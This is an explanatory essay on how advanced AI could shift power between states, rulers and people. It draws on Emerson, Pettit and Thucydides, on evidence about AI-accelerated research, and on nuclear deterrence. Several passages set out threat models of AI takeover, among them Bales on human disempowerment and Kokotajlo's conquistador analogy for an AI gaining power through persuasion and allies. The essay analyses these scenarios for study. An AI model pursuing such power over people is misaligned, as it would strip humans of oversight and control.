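# Protecting weaker states and people during a transition to advanced AI

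## Who the weaker parties are and what makes them weak

A weaker party is a state, group or person that another party could harm or coerce without losing much itself. Advanced AI may change how much power states, companies and people have over one another. Researchers disagree about whether it will create more weaker parties, and about which treaties, alliances, laws or technical safeguards would protect them.

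Four relationships between stronger and weaker parties come up most often. Leading states, above all the United States and China, are more powerful than all other states, including middle powers (states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match those two in AI). Rulers are more powerful than the people they rule, and the owners of AI systems are more powerful than people who work for a living. AI systems may one day be more powerful than humans. Some authors also count animals and AI systems themselves among the weaker parties.

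The same person can be the weaker party in one relationship and the stronger party in another, which makes protection harder. An AI-run security service might help a small country resist its neighbour and also help its president watch his critics.

### Advanced AI and the transition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The transition is the period in which AI moves from helping people with their work to doing most of the work that states, armies and firms now need people to do. It has no agreed start or finish. Its length matters because alliances and laws take years to build.

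In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) describes two feedback loops that could speed up AI development. In the technical loop, AI tools help researchers build better AI, and in the economic loop, profits from AI pay for more research. He adds that diminishing returns could weaken both. If the loops run fast for one developer and slowly for the rest, that developer could, in the extreme case, gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead.

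Forecasts of how fast AI will advance differ by decades. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar cites top AI researchers as giving a 50% chance that AI can automate all human tasks by 2047, and notes that several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. Part of this disagreement comes from definitions. Automating every human task, including plumbing, is much harder than matching competent people at most cognitive tasks, so both forecasts could be right.

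### Power as resources and power as a relation

One common definition of power is whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of goals. Bales adopts this definition from earlier writing on AI takeover and gives money, computing technology and energy generation as examples. The definition is easy to use because whichever side has more of such resources counts as stronger.

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, thought that this way of counting was a mistake. To call someone powerful means little, he argued, until we know over whom, since a person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and he proposed a rule for where that power comes from:

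$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$

Party A's power over party B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants the goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as B finds other ways of reaching them, after allowing for the drawbacks of those other ways. Likewise, B has power over A to the extent that A depends on B. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. When the two are equal, neither side has an advantage, but each may still have a great deal of power over the other.

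In Emerson's own example, two children, A and B, are each other's only playmates and take turns. Then a third child, C, moves in and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their games. B has lost leverage without becoming poorer, smaller or less fun, so a count of resources would not show the loss. Many writers on AI fear that a country or a workforce will lose its leverage in the same way, because the other side has found a substitute.

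Emerson derived four ways in which such a relation can move back towards balance:

- B can want less of what A supplies.
- B can find other suppliers.
- B can make A want the relation more, for instance by giving A status.
- B can join with others, so that A has nowhere else to go.

He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that the stronger side's demands hurt less. This makes the present demand easier to bear but leaves the weaker side just as exposed to the next one.

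Emerson's rule does not let us calculate how much one country depends on another, because he claimed only that dependence moves up or down with its two causes and left the exact function to experiment. The rule also fits threats less well than trade. A robber has power over his victim, and by Emerson's definition the victim depends on him to stay alive, but this stretches the word "depends".

### Asymmetry, inequality, vulnerability and domination

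A power asymmetry is a lasting difference in what two parties can do to each other. People often confuse it with three other things.

A rich state with no army or allies has more wealth than a poorer neighbour with a large army, but less power. Vulnerability is broader than inequality of wealth or power asymmetry, because it covers exposure to harm from any source, including floods and epidemics. It can also exist without a power asymmetry. If the poorer state disbanded its army, leaving each country open to small raids by the other, both would be vulnerable though neither would be more powerful.

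A poor state might control a strait through which a rich state gets most of its oil. The poor state has far less money and far fewer ships, but by Emerson's rule it has leverage as long as the rich state wants the oil and has no other route. The rich state could reduce that leverage by building a pipeline, or by seizing the strait if it could do so with few losses. The strait protects the poor state only if seizing it would be worse for the rich state than paying for passage.

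Domination means being exposed to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. A slave with a gentle master may go years without a beating or an unwelcome order, but he still does everything by his master's permission. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) argues that employees have latitude but not liberty if their employer could fire them for their political opinions but lets them speak as they wish at election time.

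Pettit defines domination in two steps. Someone interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if the victim doesn't know. In Pettit's example, a person learns only afterwards that someone had this power over them, but was still less than free at the time.

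The entry *Domination* (2018) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Keith Dowding's objection that, for anyone at any time, some coalition of other people could stop them from doing what they want. If that possibility alone counts as domination, everybody dominates everybody and the complaint is worthless. Pettit and Christian List replied that a crowd dominates only if it is organised to act as one agent. Frank Lovett widened this to "latent teams", groups that for some specific reason have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. The diners in an expensive restaurant are a latent team because they can count on one another, and on the staff, to remove a homeless man who walks in to use the toilet. Students could in principle drive a professor from the room, but they are not a latent team because no student has reason to expect the others to join in.

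These replies seem to save the idea, but they make domination depend partly on what people expect of each other. That is acceptable here, because a small state has more to fear from three neighbours with a joint command than from thirty that have never cooperated.

On Pettit's test, people have enough security when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere, so they don't need complete insulation from that power. Law provides much of this security, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism are sometimes enough. Domination can therefore shrink while an asymmetry persists. A big state that must answer to a court or a strong alliance may still have more military power than its neighbour, but it can no longer interfere as it pleases. Weaker parties can thus become safer either by closing the gap or by putting a check on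 the stronger party.

Bales applies similar terms to AI systems and humans, and distinguishes three ways people could lose power. He defines domination as illegitimate power over people. (This definition includes a judgement, whereas Pettit means "unchecked" as a plain description.) Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, if they lived comfortably in a world whose direction they no longer affected. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he finds the case for that speculative.

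### The Athenian ultimatum to Melos

In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenians sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a small island in the Aegean. The Melians were Spartan colonists who had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land, then became openly hostile. Thucydides presents the negotiation between the Athenians and the Melians as a dialogue in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Crawley's translation, 1914). The wording is probably his own, so the speeches are better evidence of how a well-informed Athenian understood power than of what the envoys said.

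The Athenians refused to discuss justice, saying that right is in question only between equals, "while the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." Melos could become a tribute-paying ally and keep its land, or it could face a siege. The Athenians would not let it stay neutral, because their subjects would take a free island as a sign of Athenian weakness.

The Melians argued that Athens might fall one day and would then want others to respect appeals to fairness, and that attacking one neutral would turn every other neutral into an enemy. They also said that the fortunes of war are uncertain, that the gods favour the just, and that Sparta would come to help Melos, its colony, if only out of shame. The Athenians answered that they feared their own subjects more than Sparta, and that hope ruins people who have nothing else. They said the Spartans were bold mainly in their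 own interest and were unlikely to cross to an island while Athens ruled the sea.

The Melians refused to submit, asked again for neutrality, and held out into the winter. They twice captured parts of the besiegers' lines. No Spartan army came. After reinforcements arrived from Athens and someone inside the city betrayed it, the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery, and settled 500 colonists on the island.

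Comparing resources predicts who would win the siege, but it explains less well why the siege took place, since Melos had been small and Athens large long before the fleet sailed. Emerson's rule explains this better, and most of the dialogue reads like an argument about its terms. The Melians brought up neutrals and precedents to try to show that Athens needed something from them, and they brought up Sparta to claim that they had an alternative. The Athenians denied both. They wanted a demonstration of power for their subjects, and they could get that from a conquered Melos as well as from an obedient one, so the Melians had nothing to withhold.

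Pettit's definition explains what was wrong with the offer. If the Melians had accepted and Athens had always treated them well, they would still have kept their farms and lives only at Athens's discretion, like a slave with a kind master. Many people would reasonably choose that over what followed their refusal. But the definition doesn't predict whether a dominating power will attack, and dependence is a better guide to that.

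### How power is spread today

A claim that AI has widened a gap needs a baseline, which for states is usually economic output. The table gives shares of the world total in 2025 from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries.

| | Population | GDP | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.3% | 14.6% | 9.9% |
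| China | 17.5% | 19.6% | 11.7% |
| Euro area | 4.5% | 11.4% | 25.2% |
| India | 18.2% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| 58 low-income developing countries | 20.0% | 4.5% | 1.7% |

Output per person is about fifteen times as high in the United States as in the low-income group. No single state accounts for close to half of total output.

The ranking of the largest economies depends on whether GDP is measured at market exchange rates or by purchasing power. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* cites IMF projections at market rates, which put the United States at $31.8 trillion of the world's $123.6 trillion, or 26%. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives about $20.7 trillion for China, or 17%. Hadshar writes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, but the United States now slightly exceeds that share at market rates. Market rates are probably the better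 guide to which states can buy chips and weapons abroad, while purchasing power is probably the better guide to what a state can do at home. Any claim that the gap between states is widening should use the same measure at the start and end of the period.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74% of the world's people, about six billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. The other 26% lived in democracies, with 19% in electoral democracies, which hold free and fair elections, and 7% in liberal ones, which also have working checks on the executive and equal civil liberties. The figures come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which grades countries with the help of thousands of experts.

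The share of people living in democracies can jump when a country is reclassified, because its whole population changes category at once. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, and the share of people in Western Europe and North America living in liberal democracies fell from 82% to 42% in a single year. V-Dem's continuous index, weighted by population, avoids these jumps and still shows a drop of 30% from its peak in 2003. So if fewer people live in democracies in 2035 than today, that alone will not show that AI was responsible, because the decline was already well under way. Evidence of AI's role would have to be a break in the trend, or a case where AI visibly let a ruler do without people he had needed before.

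None of these figures measures dependence. The poor state with the strait would appear in the IMF's table only as a small share of GDP. Its leverage depends on what others get from it and how quickly they could get that elsewhere.

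## Whether AI will widen the gap between states

Some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to leave every other state behind for good. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine and reconstruct it from public statements by researchers and company heads. In their version, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage because it can neutralise any rival's defences with few resources.

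1. A lead in AI compounds, because AI speeds up AI research.
2. The lead turns into industrial and military strength.
3. Other states cannot close the gap by buying, copying or stealing the technology.
4. Nuclear weapons do not limit what the leader can do.

It also assumes that the leading state keeps control of its own AI. Writers who doubt this expect the AI to end up with the power, whichever government built it.

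One state can dominate all the others only if all four premises hold. Some countries would be vulnerable even if fewer than four held, because a state without nuclear weapons gains little from other states having them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The first premise rests on Bales's technical loop, in which AI helps build better AI. Those who expect dominance think that once AI does much of the research, the gap will grow ever faster, until even a lead that started small is impossible to close. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, though strictly the term means AI that designs its own successor without human help.

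Whether the process can sustain itself depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned this into a condition. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given capability. Let $C$ be capability, and let $\dot{A}$ be the rate at which $A$ improves. An elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and chips held fixed, progress speeds up by itself if

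$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$

The first term measures how past progress affects further progress. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1 because improvements get harder to find. The second term, AI's contribution, is the effect of better algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of higher capability on the speed of the search for better algorithms. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls unless companies keep adding people and chips.

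Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for the overall ability of AI models. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, enough to double it roughly every five points. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, which doubles it roughly every eight points. So in September 2026 the loop looked too weak to sustain itself, but they also found signs that it was strengthening. Their estimate relies on shaky reports of how much AI helps engineers.

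Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gives several such measures in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that the model Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing with low confidence that staff were working about 1.55 times as fast.

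Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 its model achieved a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 a newer one achieved a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But somebody had already chosen the goal and how to score it. Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job, and it may turn out to be the bottleneck.

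Later figures show the same trend. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a short instruction while a human supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

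None of this shows that AI as a whole is improving faster. For most of 2026, sceptics could fairly say that nobody had demonstrated a sustained doubling in the pace of research. In its August risk report, Anthropic denied that its models had enabled it to make two years of progress in one. METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November.

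METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR's overall range for the speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). Anthropic staff who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive. Either they greatly overestimated their productivity, or most of the gain did not translate into faster improvement in the models.

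Readers have good reason to be careful with the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned the report and that it came out about two weeks before the company's planned sale of shares. These facts don't show that METR is wrong, but outsiders have to take its judgement largely on trust.

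The best estimate is now that the pace doubled at one company over one year, which could still be a one-off step. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is stricter than a doubling, because each gain has to make the next one come faster without extra people or chips. One year at twice the old pace doesn't show whether that is happening.

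Faster research widens the gap between states only if the followers speed up less than the leader. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one and AI doubles the pace of research at both. The Chinese laboratory is still six months behind, although those six months now contain as much progress as a year used to. The lead grows in months only if the follower's AI is too weak to give the same boost, or if the follower has too few chips to use it.

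Public rankings don't show any company far ahead of the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. Voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58% of the time, according to the chess formula that inspired these ratings. But such votes are a poor measure of ability in hacking or weapons research, and they cover only models that the public can use. METR saw three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything on sale.

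### From better AI to more output

A post by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that superintelligence could make the United States economically dominant, to the point of producing, for example, 99% of world GDP. The post doesn't show how long that would take, but it is easy to calculate.

At market exchange rates the United States has about 25% of world output, so it produces one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. With a 99% share it would produce 99 dollars for every one. The ratio of American output to everyone else's must therefore rise by a factor of

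$\frac{99}{1/3} = 297$

This takes about 8.2 more doublings than the rest of the world manages in the same period. If the United States grows at 30% a year and everyone else at 3%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year, and the number of years is

$t = \frac{\ln 297}{\ln(1.30/1.03)} \approx 24$

With growth of 100% a year it takes under nine years. The table shows how the answer changes with both growth rates.

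| US growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Years until US share is 50% | Years until US share is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 87 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 24 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 9 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 71 |

No large economy has sustained growth near 30%. China's best decades averaged about 10% a year. The faster rows assume that AI and robots remove limits that have applied to every large economy.

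If they do, the 99% figure matters little. In the second row, the United States would outproduce all other countries combined after about five years. Raising its share from 90% to 99% would take another ten years and probably wouldn't add much to its power. Other countries would also have doubled their own output by the end of those 24 years, so they would be richer than they are today but much weaker relative to the United States.

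The last row matters most for weaker states. If AI also lets the rest of the world grow at 20%, the United States would need 71 years to reach 99%, even at 30% growth. Forethought gives two reasons why growth might spread. First, AI needs factories, physical labour, know-how and supplier relationships to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. Second, companies that produce a general-purpose technology often keep only a small share of its benefits, especially when several of them compete on price.

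The rest of the world would have something that AI needs, but by Emerson's rule this gives it leverage only until AI and robots can supply substitutes, such as factories in the United States that build other factories. No one knows how long that will take.

Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why research gains might not reach the wider economy. AI could become very good at the narrow tasks that improve AI, where a computer can score each attempt, without becoming as good at the broad range of work that people pay for. A company could then have a large lead in AI while its country's GDP hardly grew.

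In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks (described in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Their expertise in AI doesn't necessarily extend to how fast a country can build physical infrastructure such as shipyards.

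### From better AI to military strength

The dominance doctrine lists many possible weapons: new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences, cyberattacks that disable a rival's forces, and huge swarms of coordinated drones. AI could help design all of these, but a design is useless until someone builds the weapon and trains an army to use it.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon suggests that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. He thinks this probably depends more on the country's politics than on its AI. He argues that even if AI works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, someone still has to set up factories and production processes, and then the armed forces have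 to make thousands of further decisions about how to use the drones. At each step people disagree, hide information and protect their own departments.

Delay gives rivals time to respond, but it doesn't protect everyone. Azerbaijan adopted drones early and used them to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon expects early users of military AI to gain similar advantages against opponents without nuclear weapons, and sometimes against nuclear states over territory those states don't consider vital.

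He guesses that such AI will help defenders more than attackers once several states have it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can find them and more accurate weapons can hit them. Hacking could also make leaders less confident that a complicated operation will work, which would mildly discourage them from starting one. But he allows that if only one side could disable the other's communications while keeping its own secure, its conventional forces might do very well, at least for a while. A small state would face this danger from a much more advanced neighbour.

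### Buying, copying and stealing AI

A country that cannot build frontier AI can try to buy access to it, which was simple for most of the past few years. But in 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's cyber-defence programme. A government without access to such a model has to wait for others to find and report the flaws in the software that its banks and hospitals use.

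Forethought treats what happened with Mythos as a sign that allies of the United States could lose access to frontier AI. A model that finds vulnerabilities can help attackers as much as defenders, so developers and governments can have genuine safety reasons for limiting who gets it. Those reasons will probably apply to later models too, but the effect on an excluded country is the same whatever the motive.

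The second route is copying. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap has not shrunk steadily. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model's lead grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

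A four-month lag was short at the old pace of progress, but if the leaders are now improving twice as fast, a follower that far behind is missing as much progress as eight months used to bring. The measured lag also excludes models that companies don't release. A country that relies on open weights depends on some developer, probably a foreign one, continuing to publish them.

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Laboratories are aware of the risk. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to make its models much harder to steal by the time AI had doubled its rate of progress. It is uncertain whether a company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and a successful thief has good reason to hide the theft.

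Computing power limits all three routes. A country can run only as many AI workers as its chips allow, however good its models are. In a 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the AI supercomputing power it could trace was in the United States, about 15% was in China, and about a tenth was in all other countries combined. The survey covered only part of the world's total, but there is little doubt about the ranking.

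If a state with a hundredth of America's chips stole America's best model, it could run about a hundredth as many copies. That might be plenty for running a tax office or finding flaws in its own software, but it would not be enough to compete in research or weapons design, where thousands of copies can work on a problem at once. The number of chips a state has is therefore a better guide to a lasting gap than how many months its models lag behind.

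A country can't close the gap by buying chips alone. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a model of what a state needs for its own AI, including electricity, cooling water, data and skilled workers. Each takes a different length of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips can stall for lack of electricity. The paper compares AI to combat aircraft, because a country that buys jets but can't design or build them still depends on its supplier. The model contains no data and makes no numerical forecasts, so it is useful as little more than a checklist.

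American companies in turn depend on several allied countries for chips and manufacturing equipment, which gives those allies some leverage while that dependence lasts.

### Whether nuclear weapons still protect the states that have them

A nuclear state can be far weaker than its rival and still be very dangerous to invade. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a state this weak would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today North Korea can threaten to destroy cities without first defeating anyone's army. This threat works as long as North Korea has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate.

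Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher whose essays on superintelligence are among the main sources for the dominance doctrine. He thinks AI will end the protection that nuclear weapons give states. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how this would happen. Superintelligent AI would use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons, and vast numbers of small autonomous drones would disable them. Amadori and colleagues report that Aschenbrenner also expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If he is right, a state could have a large nuclear arsenal and still be unable to resist.

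Fearon disagrees. The leader would need either a first strike that destroys nearly every enemy weapon or a defence that stops nearly all of them, and he thinks both are out of reach. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions.

If an attack plan has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99.9% chance of success, the whole plan works only about 37% of the time. Real attackers can build in backups, so this figure isn't a forecast. But a leader would want to be almost certain of success before risking the loss of several cities, and no test could provide that certainty.

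The defender can also make the task harder, often at modest cost:

- It can add decoys, or keep bombers in the air.
- It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.
- If AI made the oceans transparent, it could move its submarines to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.
- If missile defence became nearly perfect, it could deliver weapons by other means, including underwater drones or bombs smuggled into the attacker's country beforehand.

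Russia has already been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, partly because it worries about American defences.

This reply is weakest on timing. Fearon is probably right that countermeasures exist, but building submarines and reorganising a command system takes years. If AI progresses fast enough, a state might know which countermeasure would work and still be exposed for a year or two before it is in place. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against present forces more likely to succeed, but thinks leaders would still rarely find the gamble worthwhile. He also admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he adds that nuclear war might not be among our top five problems then.

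The countermeasures are also dangerous. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, since the weapons are simple and not connected to networks, but they worry about what frightened governments would do to protect their arsenals. A government might give more officers authority to launch, or set up a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either would make it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation, but would also raise the risk of accidental war. A state might also strike first if it merely believed that a rival was about to neutralise its weapons.

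On balance, Fearon's case against the claim that AI would let one state conquer another nuclear power looks stronger than Aschenbrenner's case for it. Fearon has to show only that a leader can't be confident of success, while Aschenbrenner has to show that an attack or defence would work almost perfectly the first time.

But most states have no nuclear weapons, and neither side of this debate gives them much reason to feel safe. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They expect a state with far better AI to start and win more conventional wars of this kind. If the United States lost the AI race, it would still be safe from invasion, but protecting other states would be much harder.

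Nuclear weapons don't preserve economic leverage. A nuclear state whose share of world output fell to 1% could still deter an invasion, as North Korea does. But it couldn't expect much influence over trade rules or technical standards, because other states would have little need for its markets or goods.

### Poorer countries

Hardly any of the 58 low-income countries in the IMF's figures could hope to build frontier AI. How they fare will depend on how much they can use it and how it affects their exports.

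The UN Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a long period in which poorer countries had been catching up, because countries start with very different levels of internet access, skills and computing power.

Early data on use fit the worry that AI will widen the gap between states. Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude in 2025 with its working-age population. Use in Singapore was 4.6 times what its population would predict, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The figures cover only one company's product, and people in poorer countries may prefer free alternatives, so the gap in all AI use could be smaller.

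In a later edition of the same research, Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the user's input. People with less schooling may therefore get less out of the same model, even with equal access.

There is also a good case that AI could narrow the gap, because expert help is scarcest in poor countries and so worth most there. A rural clinic with no doctor would gain more from cheap and reliable medical advice than a hospital in Singapore that already has specialists. The same goes for teaching, engineering and legal help. Poor countries also wouldn't have to pay for the research. If open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier and competition keeps prices low, a country could get most of the benefit of frontier AI for the cost of phones, electricity and an internet connection.

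Many poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour. If AI answers customer calls and robots sew shirts, rich countries will need less of that labour. A country could have better clinics and schools than before and still lose the exports that paid for its imports and gave other countries a reason to care what happened to it.

Faster growth in poorer countries may not close the gap either. The low-income group has about a fifteenth of America's output per person. Suppose cheap AI lets the group's output per person grow at 10% a year, which would be exceptional by past standards. If America's grew at 3%, the group would catch up in about 41 years. If America's grew at 30%, it would go from fifteen times the group's level to about eighty times within a decade, even though people in the poorer countries would be more than twice as rich by then.

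## What earlier gaps in technology did to weaker peoples

Europe has about 8% of the world's land, but between 1492 and 1914 Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of the world, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016). Some writers on AI see this as a warning. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* notes that Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution helped it build a global empire, and suggests that AI could enable an even more extreme seizure of power. How far the warning applies depends on how large the earlier technological leads were and what else helped the conquerors.

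### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI could take over without becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, using three conquerors from the early sixteenth century as examples. His argument would apply equally to takeover by a small state or a company.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people. On his way inland he recruited allies from Tlaxcala, a city whose people resented the Aztecs. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but in 1520 its people rose against him and he fought his way out with heavy losses. He took shelter in Tlaxcala and gathered more allies for a general uprising. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards, about 1% or less of his army, and between 80,000 and 200,000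 local warriors. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him, and ruled through him for some months before killing him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppets, but the most important one, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards didn't control the whole region until 1572.

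Portugal wanted to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean and shut its rivals out of the trade. Afonso de Albuquerque tried to do this with, usually, about a thousand European soldiers. According to De Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, Portugal captured Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, but an attack on Aden failed in 1513. Aden guards the entrance to the Red Sea, so rival merchants kept a route to Egypt and Europe. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that Albuquerque had carried out the plan by 1513.

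All three had modestly better weapons than most of their opponents. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and most of the fighting was with swords. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He concludes that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on other peoples while their opponents had never dealt with such invaders. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies who help win the next battle.

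Critics reply that Kokotajlo underrates disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after the city had driven Cortés out, and it killed his allies too, so it doesn't explain how he got so far. But it killed the new Aztec emperor within months of his taking office. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Albuquerque succeeded without any epidemic, as Kokotajlo points out, but he took ports and left the empires behind them alone. In none of the three cases did a tiny force take over an empire that disease had not already disrupted.

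Bengal, a region of more than 20 million people, is a better example for Kokotajlo's argument. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers, roughly two thirds of them Indian, against some 50,000. One of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed with Clive to hold back and become ruler afterwards. Most of the opposing army never fought. Within eight years the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

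### Whether Europeans had a military edge before industry

The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks gunpowder explains most of Europe's success. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, he argues that Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons by the eighteenth century, although the technology came from China and armies across Asia used it expertly. He attributes the lead to how European rulers competed, which he models as a winner-take-all tournament.

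A simple contest shows how this could work. Suppose two rulers fight over a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their combined military strength. If a unit of strength costs each of them 1, both will buy 25 units, or 50 in total. If a unit costs one of them 4 instead, the total falls to 20, because the weaker ruler can't afford to keep up and the stronger one doesn't have to try as hard. Military effort, and the improvements that come from it, should therefore be greatest between rivals of similar strength. Western Europe had several such rivals fighting almost constantly for centuries, while China often had no neighbour of comparable strength.

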